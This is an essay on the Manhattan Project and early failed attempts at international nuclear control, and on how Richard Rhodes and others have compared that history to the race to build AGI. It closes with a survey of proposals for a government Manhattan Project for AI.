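# Richard Rhodes and the Manhattan Project as an analogy for the AGI race

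## The bomb project and the failed attempts to control it, 1938–1949

Richard Rhodes is an American writer whose history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) won a Pulitzer Prize. The book follows nuclear physics from the discovery of radioactivity to Hiroshima, including the Manhattan Project, the secret US wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Many people who work on artificial intelligence read the book as a precedent. In *Richard Rhodes*, a podcast interview of May 2023, Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that AI researchers had recommended it to him because it reminded them of the progress in their own field. They expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and companies and governments are competing to get there first. The comparison rests on about a decade of history,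 in which physicists turned an unexpected laboratory discovery into a weapon and governments then failed to agree on how to control it.

### From fission to the Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found elements of about half uranium's weight in the residue. Their colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two, a process physicists call fission. A uranium nucleus is only just stable, because the force that binds its protons is barely strong enough to overcome their repulsion. A single slow neutron can make the nucleus wobble like a balloon full of water until it pinches in two and the halves fly apart with great energy.

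Splitting one atom has no noticeable effect, but each fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every fission causes two more, then after eighty doublings the number reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb this takes around a millionth of a second. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet because he feared its military uses. Within about a week of the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently had the same idea. Szilard begged his colleagues not to publish, but in April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

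A practical weapon still looked far off. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Rudolf Peierls, who reviewed Rhodes's book for The New York Review of Books in 1987, recalled that separating the two seemed "evidently" too expensive to attempt. Then in 1940 Peierls and Frisch, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need about a pound of pure uranium-235. The true figure was in the tens of kilograms, but a country at war could still consider paying for that. Soon afterwards, American physicists found a second route to a bomb. A reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that also explodes and that chemists can separate far more easily.

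Fission was a German discovery, and this frightened the refugees most. German officials held a secret meeting on it in April 1939, and their war office immediately started a project. In August Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Later scraps of news added to the fear. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg visited Copenhagen in the autumn of 1941, and Aage Bohr (1967) recalled in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* that the visit strengthened the impression there that Germany took the military possibilities seriously.

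The Einstein–Szilard letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee, which did very little. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. These figures don't support the common claim, made for example in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, that the letter launched the Manhattan Project. The main cause of the increase was a British report that drew on the Frisch–Peierls calculation, but it lay in the committee chairman's files until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had answered it.

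Once the government committed itself, the project grew very large under General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers. Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion, roughly $30 billion in 2016 money, with spending at its 1944 peak equal to about 0.4 per cent of US GDP. This was cheap by the standards of the war, about as much as nine days of American military spending. The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, but because people kept leaving, some 500,000 worked on the project in all. Most of them poured concrete or ran machinery. The separation plants and other works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60 per cent of the money, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

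Groves ran the project under a rule he called compartmentalization, which held that each worker should know only what the task in hand required. Most people at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima. Congress voted money for a purpose that very few of its members knew. But people who cannot compare notes repeat one another's mistakes, and Oppenheimer insisted on an exception that let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole problem among themselves. He had seen the effects of secrecy in the early American committees, which were, he recalled in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed, "so secret from one another that they could make little progress".

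Early in 1942, meanwhile, the German army's weapons office concluded that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that June. By the autumn Speer had given up on a wartime bomb and left the physicists a modest reactor project, which never achieved a chain reaction. Peierls thought the German physicists were probably right that separating isotopes on an industrial scale was too big an effort for Germany in wartime.

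For more than two years, the Manhattan Project hurried to beat a German programme that, unknown to the Allies, no longer aimed to produce a weapon for use in the war. The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the programme. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that no large German effort existed, but Groves wanted proof. It came in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an American mission following the armies into Europe, read captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and no near prospect of one.

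Only one scientist is known to have left for that reason. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later wrote that he quit at the end of 1944, when he heard that the Germans had abandoned the bomb. Rhodes told Patel that it was May 1945, after Germany's defeat, but Rotblat's own date is the better evidence, and it means he left while the war in Europe was still on. Rotblat said many colleagues who stayed told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Peierls added that people at Los Alamos were working flat out and had little time or inclination to think about anything else. Most of the workforce could not have asked whether the German threat was still real, because they did not know what they were building.

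### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whose model of the nucleus as a drop of liquid had explained fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. When British officials in London told him about the project, he was astonished, because he had thought a bomb could not be built during the war. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), which draws on research at the Niels Bohr Archive, describes how quickly his attention turned to what would follow the bomb. He made his case in a memorandum to Roosevelt in July 1944 and a supplement in March 1945. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from both.

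The argument starts from the claim that no country could keep the bomb to itself. The project was immense but smaller than people had expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to make the material. Any nation with great industrial resources might soon do the same. The American lead was therefore temporary, and without an agreement on control it would give way to "a perpetual menace to human security".

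Bohr then argued that a state that suspects a rival of secretly preparing such a weapon has every reason to prepare its own, and that ordinary treaty promises do nothing to ease the suspicion. Control would require openness about industry and even military preparations, which no government would concede unless all the partners received a guarantee of common security in exchange. Bohr meant that states should tell one another what weapons work exists and let it be checked, not that they should publish weapon designs.

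From these two premises, Bohr concluded that Roosevelt and Churchill should tell Stalin about the project before anyone used the bomb, and open talks on control at once. The Soviet Union was still an ally in 1944, but Oppenheimer remembered that Bohr felt quite certain the alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. An approach made before the weapon was ready could pass for friendly advice, while a later one would have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion". The first conversation need not reveal anything technical. Bohr suggested asking what each partner's attitude would be if an atomic bomb proved possible, as every physicist already knew it might. He thought the reply would itself be informative, because a government could judge the others' sincerity only by asking what concessions they would make.

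Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944 and Roosevelt on 26 August, according to Aaserud, though popular accounts often confuse the order. The meeting with Churchill went badly. The president of the Royal Society had worried beforehand about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper", and Churchill, three weeks from D-Day, spent much of the time arguing with his science adviser. Six days later, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) tried to repair the damage, noting that the small size of the effort was relevant to any future competition. Roosevelt was charming when they met and said he would take the matter up with Churchill.

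He did so in September, at his house at Hyde Park, New York. The photographed copy that Churchill later sent to the US Secretary of War (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*) is dated 18 September 1944, with "actually 19th" noted in the margin. In the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about the project with a view to international control. They agreed that the bomb might perhaps, "after mature consideration", be used against the Japanese, and they ordered enquiries into Bohr to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote privately that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". The two leaders were already considering Japan as a target two months before Goudsmit opened the Strasbourg papers, which helps to explain why the news from Strasbourg changed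 so little.

They had turned down something Bohr never proposed. Oppenheimer pointed out that Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin, with a public announcement only after the governments had reached some understanding. Suspicion of Bohr also played a part. Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist he had known for years, had sent him a friendly letter inviting him to Russia. Bohr answered with the help of British intelligence, but the correspondence still counted against him. It is also unclear how far Roosevelt had ever agreed. Days later, Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president had apparently professed ignorance of the subject when Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who was Bohr's go-between, had raised it.

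Another chance came in the summer of 1945. A panel of scientists recommended that the United States talk to its allies about the future before any firm decision to use the bomb, and the committee advising the new president, Harry Truman, agreed that he should do so at the Potsdam conference in July. Instead, Truman strolled over to Stalin without his interpreter and remarked that America had a new and quite powerful weapon. Oppenheimer said this "was carrying casualness rather far."

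### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan and the Baruch Plan

Negotiation therefore began after Hiroshima, when only one side had the bomb. In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy, and the committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal, which soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

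The Acheson–Lilienthal Report records a unanimous conclusion that outlawing the bomb and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban would not be a sufficient safeguard. Many of the steps toward a bomb are also steps toward peaceful atomic power, so inspectors would have to judge whether a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose. The report cites an estimate that a single separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to pry into the lives of foreign engineers, and the work would be too dreary to attract good people. They would also lag behind the technology, because "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" whose design one has never heard of.

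The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous: uranium mines and refineries, separation plants, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries would keep the safer work, such as medical tracers, small research reactors, and power stations burning "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would adulterate so that it did not readily explode.

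This division was meant to provide warning time, the interval between detecting a breach of an agreement and the violator having a usable weapon. If a government opened its own uranium mine, nobody would have to establish what the mine was for, because no government was allowed to run one. Nearly all the work of making a bomb would still lie ahead. If a government instead diverted fuel from a power reactor it lawfully operated, it would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive products, remove the denaturant in a sizeable plant of its own, and build a weapons works. Barnard and colleagues thought that two or three years might pass before it had a small number of bombs.

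The hardest case was a government that seized the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could offer little more than token resistance. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would alert everybody and the other powers could take over similar facilities at home. This protection came more from balance between the powers than from delay. The plan also depended on technical facts that might change. Uranium was the one indispensable raw material, and better methods might some day make denatured fuel explosive. The Authority was therefore to do weapons research itself, so that it would learn of such developments first.

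The United States would move from monopoly to international control in stages, starting with control of raw materials. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release of information might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The most sensitive question was when American bomb-making would stop. The committee said it would have to stop at some point, but named no date and did not require a halt when the Authority opened.

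President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch put the revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His main change was to add sanctions. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment and wanted no country to be able to veto it in the Security Council.

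He also set conditions for American disarmament, which the earlier plan had left open. Under the terms Evatt relayed to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate control system was working and "condign punishments" were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), America would guarantee the elimination of its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. From Moscow's point of view, this meant submitting Soviet mines and laboratories to foreign control while the only nuclear power kept its weapons until it was satisfied that the conditions had been met.

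The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later by reversing the order. He proposed a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. All stocks would be destroyed within three months (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). Measures to ensure compliance could come afterwards, and the veto would stay. This would have disarmed the United States at once and left it no way to know what the Soviet Union was doing.

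Neither government conceded much. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show that a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained in October 1946 that his side seemed to oppose any verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. On 31 December the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council still had to agree. Talks continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

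### Would Stalin have built it anyway?

Stalin would probably have pursued the bomb whatever the United States proposed. Holloway notes that Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, and that his diplomats' careful attention to the UN talks does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. By criticising Baruch's plan and offering a respectable alternative, they could deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The Department of Energy history records a hint of this from the time of the talks, when a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside interference.

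*The atomic bomb*, an essay on Rhodes's book from the philosophy blog Understanding Society, raises a more general objection, that the incentives to cheat were too strong for a scheme that depended on voluntary compliance. This is a little unfair to Bohr, who wanted every major technical enterprise, including military ones, open to international control. A stronger objection is that his plan required a dictatorship that hid its prison camps and harvests from its own citizens to let foreigners inspect its factories, and he had no means of making it agree. Bohr knew this, and in 1950 he conceded that openness would demand greater changes from countries developing in "temporary seclusion" than from others.

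One reply is that nobody tried what Bohr proposed. Everything Holloway cites dates from after Hiroshima, when Stalin faced a rival that had built the weapon without telling him and used it twice. Bohr had warned in March 1945 that an offer in those circumstances would look like coercion, so the failure of the Baruch Plan does not show how an approach in 1944 would have gone. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. An early approach would have risked little, because Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project and Roosevelt would have disclosed very little by admitting it existed.

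This reply shows that Bohr's advice was worth taking, but not that it would have worked. The same spying also weakens the case for it, because Stalin had started a small bomb programme by 1943, while the alliance was at its warmest. Bohr later relied less on Soviet consent. In a 1948 memorandum to the US Secretary of State, he argued that America should offer full mutual openness whatever the likely answer, since a government that refused would be admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. Washington did not make the offer. In June 1950, a little over nine months after the Soviet test, Bohr gave up on private diplomacy for a time and published the whole story in his open letter to the United Nations. Aaserud writes that when campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons asked him to sign the Stockholm appeal that year, Bohr refused because any approach had to begin with a full exchange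 of information.

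## What Rhodes has said about AI, 2023–2026

About 15 minutes into the podcast episode of 23 May 2023, Patel told Rhodes that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had become "a cult classic in AI". Rhodes said he had not known. They talked for 157 minutes, mostly about the bomb, the Cold War and Oppenheimer's character. The segment labelled "AI progress vs Manhattan Project" lasts about six minutes, and Rhodes spent much of his speaking time there on an early cyclotron left in a drawer and the first laser, which its inventor kept in his dining room.

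### Who drew the parallels

Nearly all the parallels between AI and the bomb came from Patel. He compared the discovery that neural networks can learn almost any function to Szilard's idea of a chain reaction. He said that extending scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI models as they get larger, by two more orders of magnitude gave something like human-level intelligence. He thought people in the field must feel they had reached about page 400 of the book. Later he called Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, "basically" the Szilard of AI, because Sutskever had seen ten years earlier where larger networks would lead. A friend in great demand for making AI chips run efficiently also reminded him of the scarce specialists on the wartime separation machines.

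Rhodes did not dispute these comparisons or endorse them one by one. He told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He said it was frightening a lot of people, while others refused to face it. Some wanted laws to control it, "which certainly we should do", he said, adding that laws had had some success with nuclear weapons. "But people have no idea what's coming, do they?" He gave no reasons for his estimate of AI's impact and did not say which laws he had in mind. When Patel asked why some physicists had forecast the bomb so well, Rhodes replied that scientists care about the work in front of them and may not be the best people to predict where it leads.

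He spoke at greater length about whether anyone could have prevented the bomb, telling Patel that even without the war it would have been "essentially inevitable, though perhaps not such an accelerated program". Reproducing fission required no new equipment. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about it in the newspaper during a haircut, ran to his laboratory with the haircut unfinished and reproduced it with apparatus from the shelf. Every country with the necessary industry began to think about a weapon.

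When Rhodes called the bomb inevitable, he meant that somebody would have built one. That leaves open how quickly it would have been built and how many countries would have built it. Rhodes himself said that fear of Germany set the pace. He also described how Sweden gave up its bomb programme after the Soviet Union developed hydrogen bombs, because two of those would have destroyed the country. President Kennedy had worried about thirty nuclear powers by 1980, and there are nine today. Knowledge of how to make a bomb spread much further than bombs did, so anyone who applies Rhodes's word "inevitable" to AI is using only part of his account.

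### The unintended consequence

Rhodes offered one parallel of his own towards the end of a long answer about Oppenheimer. He told Patel that he kept returning to the question about AI, and that unintended consequences linked it to the bomb. Governments had expected the bomb to increase their power, but he argued that it limited that power, because a state could no longer defend its borders by all-out war against another nuclear state. He cited deaths from war, which had risen almost exponentially since the eighteenth century, to 15 million in 1943 alone, then fell to one or two million a year after 1945 and stayed there.

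The figures don't establish the cause. Deaths would have fallen after 1945 even without Hiroshima, because the world war was over, and the long peace between the great powers that followed has other possible explanations, such as exhaustion and the two alliances that divided Europe. Rhodes's best evidence was that the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons because it feared the nuclear powers backing its enemy. That shows a nuclear power holding back in a small war, but it doesn't show that a large war would have happened without nuclear weapons.

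He was uneasy about the claim too. He told Patel that Pakistan fought a conventional border war with India in 1999 on the theory that its bombs would deter India from escalating, and he saw Russia doing the same in Ukraine. He put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in anger within fifty years at "probably higher than 10%". He cited simulations in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs, smoke from the burning cities dimmed the sun, and up to two billion people starved. "There's no such thing as a machine that doesn't malfunction sooner or later," he said. On this account, nuclear weapons have brought peace but also a standing risk of catastrophe, and eighty years is too short a time to say whether the peace was worth the risk.

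Rhodes never explained what the equivalent of nuclear deterrence would be for AI. Deterrence works, where it does, because each side knows the other could destroy it in return. Without something similar, the bomb's history gives no particular reason to expect an AI race to end in restraint.

### Openness, and "a Manhattan Project for X"

Rhodes admired Bohr's solution to nuclear weapons, which was openness between states. Asked who had been the wisest leader of the nuclear age, he praised Oppenheimer's advice after the war, then said that he increasingly favoured Bohr. He explained to Patel how openness might work now. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Missouri to Moscow. If both countries removed the warheads from their missiles and stored them ten miles away, where each could watch the other, an attack would take about three hours to prepare and deliver, leaving time to talk.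 "You can't have secrets," he said. He was speaking about nuclear weapons throughout and did not propose Bohr's openness for AI at any point in the interview.

Near the end, Patel asked whether the common comparison "a Manhattan Project for X" was naive or made sense. Rhodes thought people had used it too often, "for cancer, for this, for that", and that most problems were unlike the Manhattan Project, which had been "a very special time" and "a very special problem". The basic science was already known, so the work was mostly engineering, though some of it needed Nobel laureates. It was also a secret government project, and people who talked could go to jail. "Nobody was starting a startup", he said, with an investment company's money.

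Rhodes did not apply the test to AI. Whether AI meets the first condition depends on one's view of scaling. The researchers Patel was describing expected larger models to lead reliably to human-level intelligence. If they are right, AI too is largely an engineering problem and meets the condition. If it needs discoveries nobody has made, it is closer to cancer research, where more money does not guarantee a result. AI clearly failed the second condition in 2023, because the companies building it were the kind of investor-funded startups that Rhodes said the Manhattan Project was not.

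### Slips of memory

Rhodes was 85 and talking off the cuff, and several things he told Patel were wrong. He dated Rotblat's departure too late. He also said that the secret of the bomb "never got out", though he had earlier described Stalin holding its design in his hands before the first one fell. The secret was kept from the public and, as far as anyone knows, from Germany, but not from the Soviet Union.

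Rhodes thought there were still 30,000 to 40,000 nuclear weapons in the world. Public estimates for 2023 put the total at about 12,500. When Patel asked what share of them the International Atomic Energy Agency accounted for, Rhodes answered "All", and said its inspectors could go anywhere without asking a government's permission. After Patel objected, he acknowledged that North Korea was an exception. The agency mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them, and it does not count the warheads of the countries that have them. The closest thing to a count came from the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's strategic forces. Those inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months before the interview.

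His account of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan also needs correcting. He described a system in which each country would run its own nuclear industry and inspectors could visit whenever they liked. The plan's consultants had rejected that kind of arrangement in favour of international ownership. Rhodes allowed perhaps six months or a year between discovering a violation and everyone having to rearm, while the consultants hoped for two or three years if a country diverted reactor fuel. He first said the plan "might have worked", but a few minutes later said it would not have worked in 1946 "for sure", because satellites and other means of surveillance did not yet exist. Together, these slips make the control of nuclear weapons sound simpler and more complete than it has ever been, which matters if people use it as a model for AI.

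Patel asked how much longer the Soviet Union would have needed to build a bomb without its spies, and Rhodes said, "Probably not any longer." Soviet scientists had told him that by 1947 they had their own design, half the weight of the American plutonium bomb and twice as powerful. They tested a copy of the American one because Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief in charge, threatened to send them and their families to the camps if they didn't. The hard part of making a bomb was producing the fissile material, which a stolen design does not supply. But Soviet agents had also sent home information about plutonium and how to make it, years before 1947, and historians usually credit them with saving a year or two. Rhodes covered the espionage at length in *Dark Sun*, his later history of the hydrogen bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, assumes from the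 book that espionage was important.

### Szilard's admirers

The book's following had grown by then. *Notes on Dark Sun* attributes this partly to *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series that predicted a government project to build advanced AI. An earlier example of interest in the book is *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, published in August 2023 on the computer science blog Windows on Theory. It opens with the warning letter that Szilard drafted for Einstein in 1939 and an April 1942 letter to Stalin from the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov. Flerov told Stalin what sceptics were saying about uranium: "It would be too good if the problem could be solved."

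That disbelief is probably part of the book's appeal. Rhodes's early chapters are about a small group of people who saw what was coming and could not get anyone to listen, and people who worked on large neural networks before the networks succeeded remember something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in the Bloomberg film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) that few people believed models would get better just by getting bigger. He calls the belief that they would a "counter-cultural scientific perspective" that Anthropic's founders shared.

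Amodei counts the book among his favourites. In *Inside Anthropic* he identified with Szilard rather than Oppenheimer, and called for checks and balances in the development of AI. The choice is understandable, because Amodei warns about a technology while building it, and Szilard feared the chain reaction but still pressed the US government to act on it. Szilard had very little power over what followed, however. In July 1945 he organised a petition to ask President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering it terms and a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached Truman. The lesson for Amodei may be that the person who starts such a project should not expect to control it. As the head of one of the leading AI laboratories, Amodei is in a position much closer to Oppenheimer's.

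*Notes on Dark Sun* suggests that Rhodes's *Dark Sun* is a better guide to AI than *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the book AI researchers have picked. By the late 1940s the United States already had a new technology with both civilian and military uses and was scaling it up. It had a real communist rival that feared falling behind, its secrets were leaking, and a shortage of computing power held up the work. This sounds more like AI today than the Manhattan Project does.

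### "Moral panic"

Late in 2025 Rhodes and his wife travelled from Seattle to San Francisco, where he spoke to the employee book club at Anthropic. The club had ordered a hundred copies of the book. Rhodes has never met Amodei. The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author* (2026) describes the visit. The reporter, Cory Weinberg, interviewed Rhodes at home for the article in August 2026.

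By then he was 89, and he did not share the company's sense of living through a unique moment. He told The Information that the first thing that struck him about AI was "the moral panic side", the feeling that a new technology will destroy the world. "It's come up every time," he said. Preachers in seventeenth-century England had called coal the devil's excrement, and people had protested against the motor car. He said each new technology has a dark side and a bright side, and people "slowly surround it with social, legal, moral, cultural controls" until it becomes an ordinary part of human life. Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25 per cent. Rhodes was writing a comic novel in which robots take over a world where only children are left, and he said "the robots are so stupid and the children are so bright".

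This is less of a reversal than it first appears. In 2023 he had already called for laws, and he ended that interview by telling Patel that the telephone and television each had a good outcome and a dark side, and that people would have to learn to handle dark sides better. His view of the fear did change. In 2023 he thought people had no idea what was coming, but by 2026 he thought those who expected the worst were repeating an old mistake.

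His own work contains the best evidence against this. The fear of nuclear weapons was never a moral panic. As Rhodes told Patel, if both sides had fired their arsenals at the height of the Cold War, "it would have been the end of the human world without question". The slow process he described to The Information did take place, but the world was lucky to survive it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970, twenty-five years after Hiroshima, and by his account the United States did not begin to reduce its arsenal until the Soviet Union collapsed. Meanwhile, the arms race produced far more weapons than anyone could use, partly because the American air force, army and navy were competing for money.

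Coal is an odd example too. The preachers were wrong about the devil, but coal smoke killed people for centuries. Britain passed its Clean Air Act only in 1956, after a smog in 1952 had killed thousands of Londoners, and the world is still dealing with coal's effects on the climate. Arguing from past technologies to the next one is also weak in general, because nobody would be around to write the history of a technology that had destroyed the world. Rhodes is right that people have often feared things that turned out to be manageable, but finding out whether AI is one of them would require looking at AI itself.

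### Why people build what they fear

Many of the people building AI say openly that it might destroy civilisation. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) went through Rhodes's book to understand why they carry on. Tallarita concluded that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) is possible, somebody will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons that led physicists to build the bomb.

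The first of these is a sense of inevitability. Tallarita quotes the foreword Rhodes wrote for the book's twenty-fifth anniversary, in which Rhodes rejects the idea that noble scientists could have hidden an evil machine from the generals. He argues that fission was a fact about the world and that "the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence". This is persuasive about fission, which was there for anyone to find, but less so about the bomb, which took a government's decision and two billion dollars. A superintelligence would also be something people had to decide to pay for.

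In their 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that a bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also argued that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect against it, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. Their reasoning is hard to fault given what they knew, but it depended on the belief that Germany might be building a bomb, and that belief persisted after Germany's attempt had ended.

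Tallarita also finds in Rhodes the argument that nuclear weapons became a mark of national standing, so countries without them resented being told that only other countries needed them for security. This helps explain why states wanted the bomb once it existed, but Oppenheimer gave the physicists who made the first one a different reason to work on it. Rhodes told Patel that Oppenheimer, when recruiting young scientists for Los Alamos, took them for a walk, out of reach of hidden microphones, and said he couldn't tell them what the work was, but that it would certainly end this war and might end all war. Most of them guessed what the work was and went to Los Alamos.

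Tallarita's framing of the comparison has a problem, because he writes that these men knew the bomb could wipe out humanity. The bomb they were building could destroy a city, which fleets of ordinary bombers were already doing. Rhodes thinks the real change came with the hydrogen bomb, which can be made as large as anyone likes. Few people at Los Alamos had to ask whether their work might end the human race, but some AI researchers say theirs might, so they need a better reason for doing it than the physicists did.

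Tallarita's most personal explanation is that people can accept a danger in theory without quite believing in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would. Tallarita similarly admits that although he has pestered his friends about the dangers of superintelligence since reading about them in 2015, they have never affected how he lives.

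That cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the physicists believed in the danger completely. James Chadwick, a British Nobel laureate, realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and that some country would use it. He began taking sleeping pills. Two years later he took charge of the British mission to the Manhattan Project. In 1969 he told an interviewer that he did not think he had missed a night's pills in twenty-eight years.

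## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, and the objections

Rhodes thought people had overused the phrase "a Manhattan Project for X", and those who apply it to AI mean several different things. The wartime programme combined four features that a government could adopt separately: crash spending, state control, secrecy, and a race to get a decisive weapon before an enemy did. A plan to increase public funding for AI research rapidly would share only the first, while a plan to move the country's best AI researchers to a guarded site to beat China to superintelligence would share all four. Most objections are to secrecy or racing, so they have little force against a proposal that involves neither.

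### From slogan to federal programme

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common around 2018. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made one in The Hill. Ron Brachman, who had directed work on cognitive systems at the Pentagon's research agency, said it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old. These were mainly appeals for money and concentrated effort.

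In 2019, Martin and Halina answered calls for a Manhattan Project for AI in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Physicists had worked out most of the science of the bomb before the project began, but nobody understood the principles of intelligence. The bomb was also a well-defined problem, and everyone knew after the first test that they had succeeded, whereas researchers could not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Emigration and war had put many of the world's best physicists under one military command, while AI experts worked for competing companies. No government was spending comparable sums on a single AI project, and nothing about AI frightened people as much as Hitler had. Martin and Halina accepted only one similarity, that success meant managing the technology as well as building it. The government had ignored the Franck Report of 1945, in which scientists in Chicago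 urged it not to use the bomb militarily and predicted an arms race.

The first difference on this list is weaker now, because companies have made AI models far more capable without first discovering the principles of intelligence, largely by making the models bigger and training them for longer. But the experts still work for competing companies and still disagree about what would count as AGI.

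In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went much further than the earlier calls. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He did not think this required nationalisation, because the laboratories could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since in the 1940s even the vice-president had not known about the bomb. He called this a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also called it the only sane option. The period he named is not over, but as of December 2026 the leading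 laboratories are still separate companies competing for customers.

Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, and all twelve members approved the report. They wanted the government to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the higher of two priority grades for American defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so chipmakers would have had to fill the project's orders first. The recommendation would leave the companies in private hands, and it does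 not mention secrecy. Congress does not appear to have adopted either measure.

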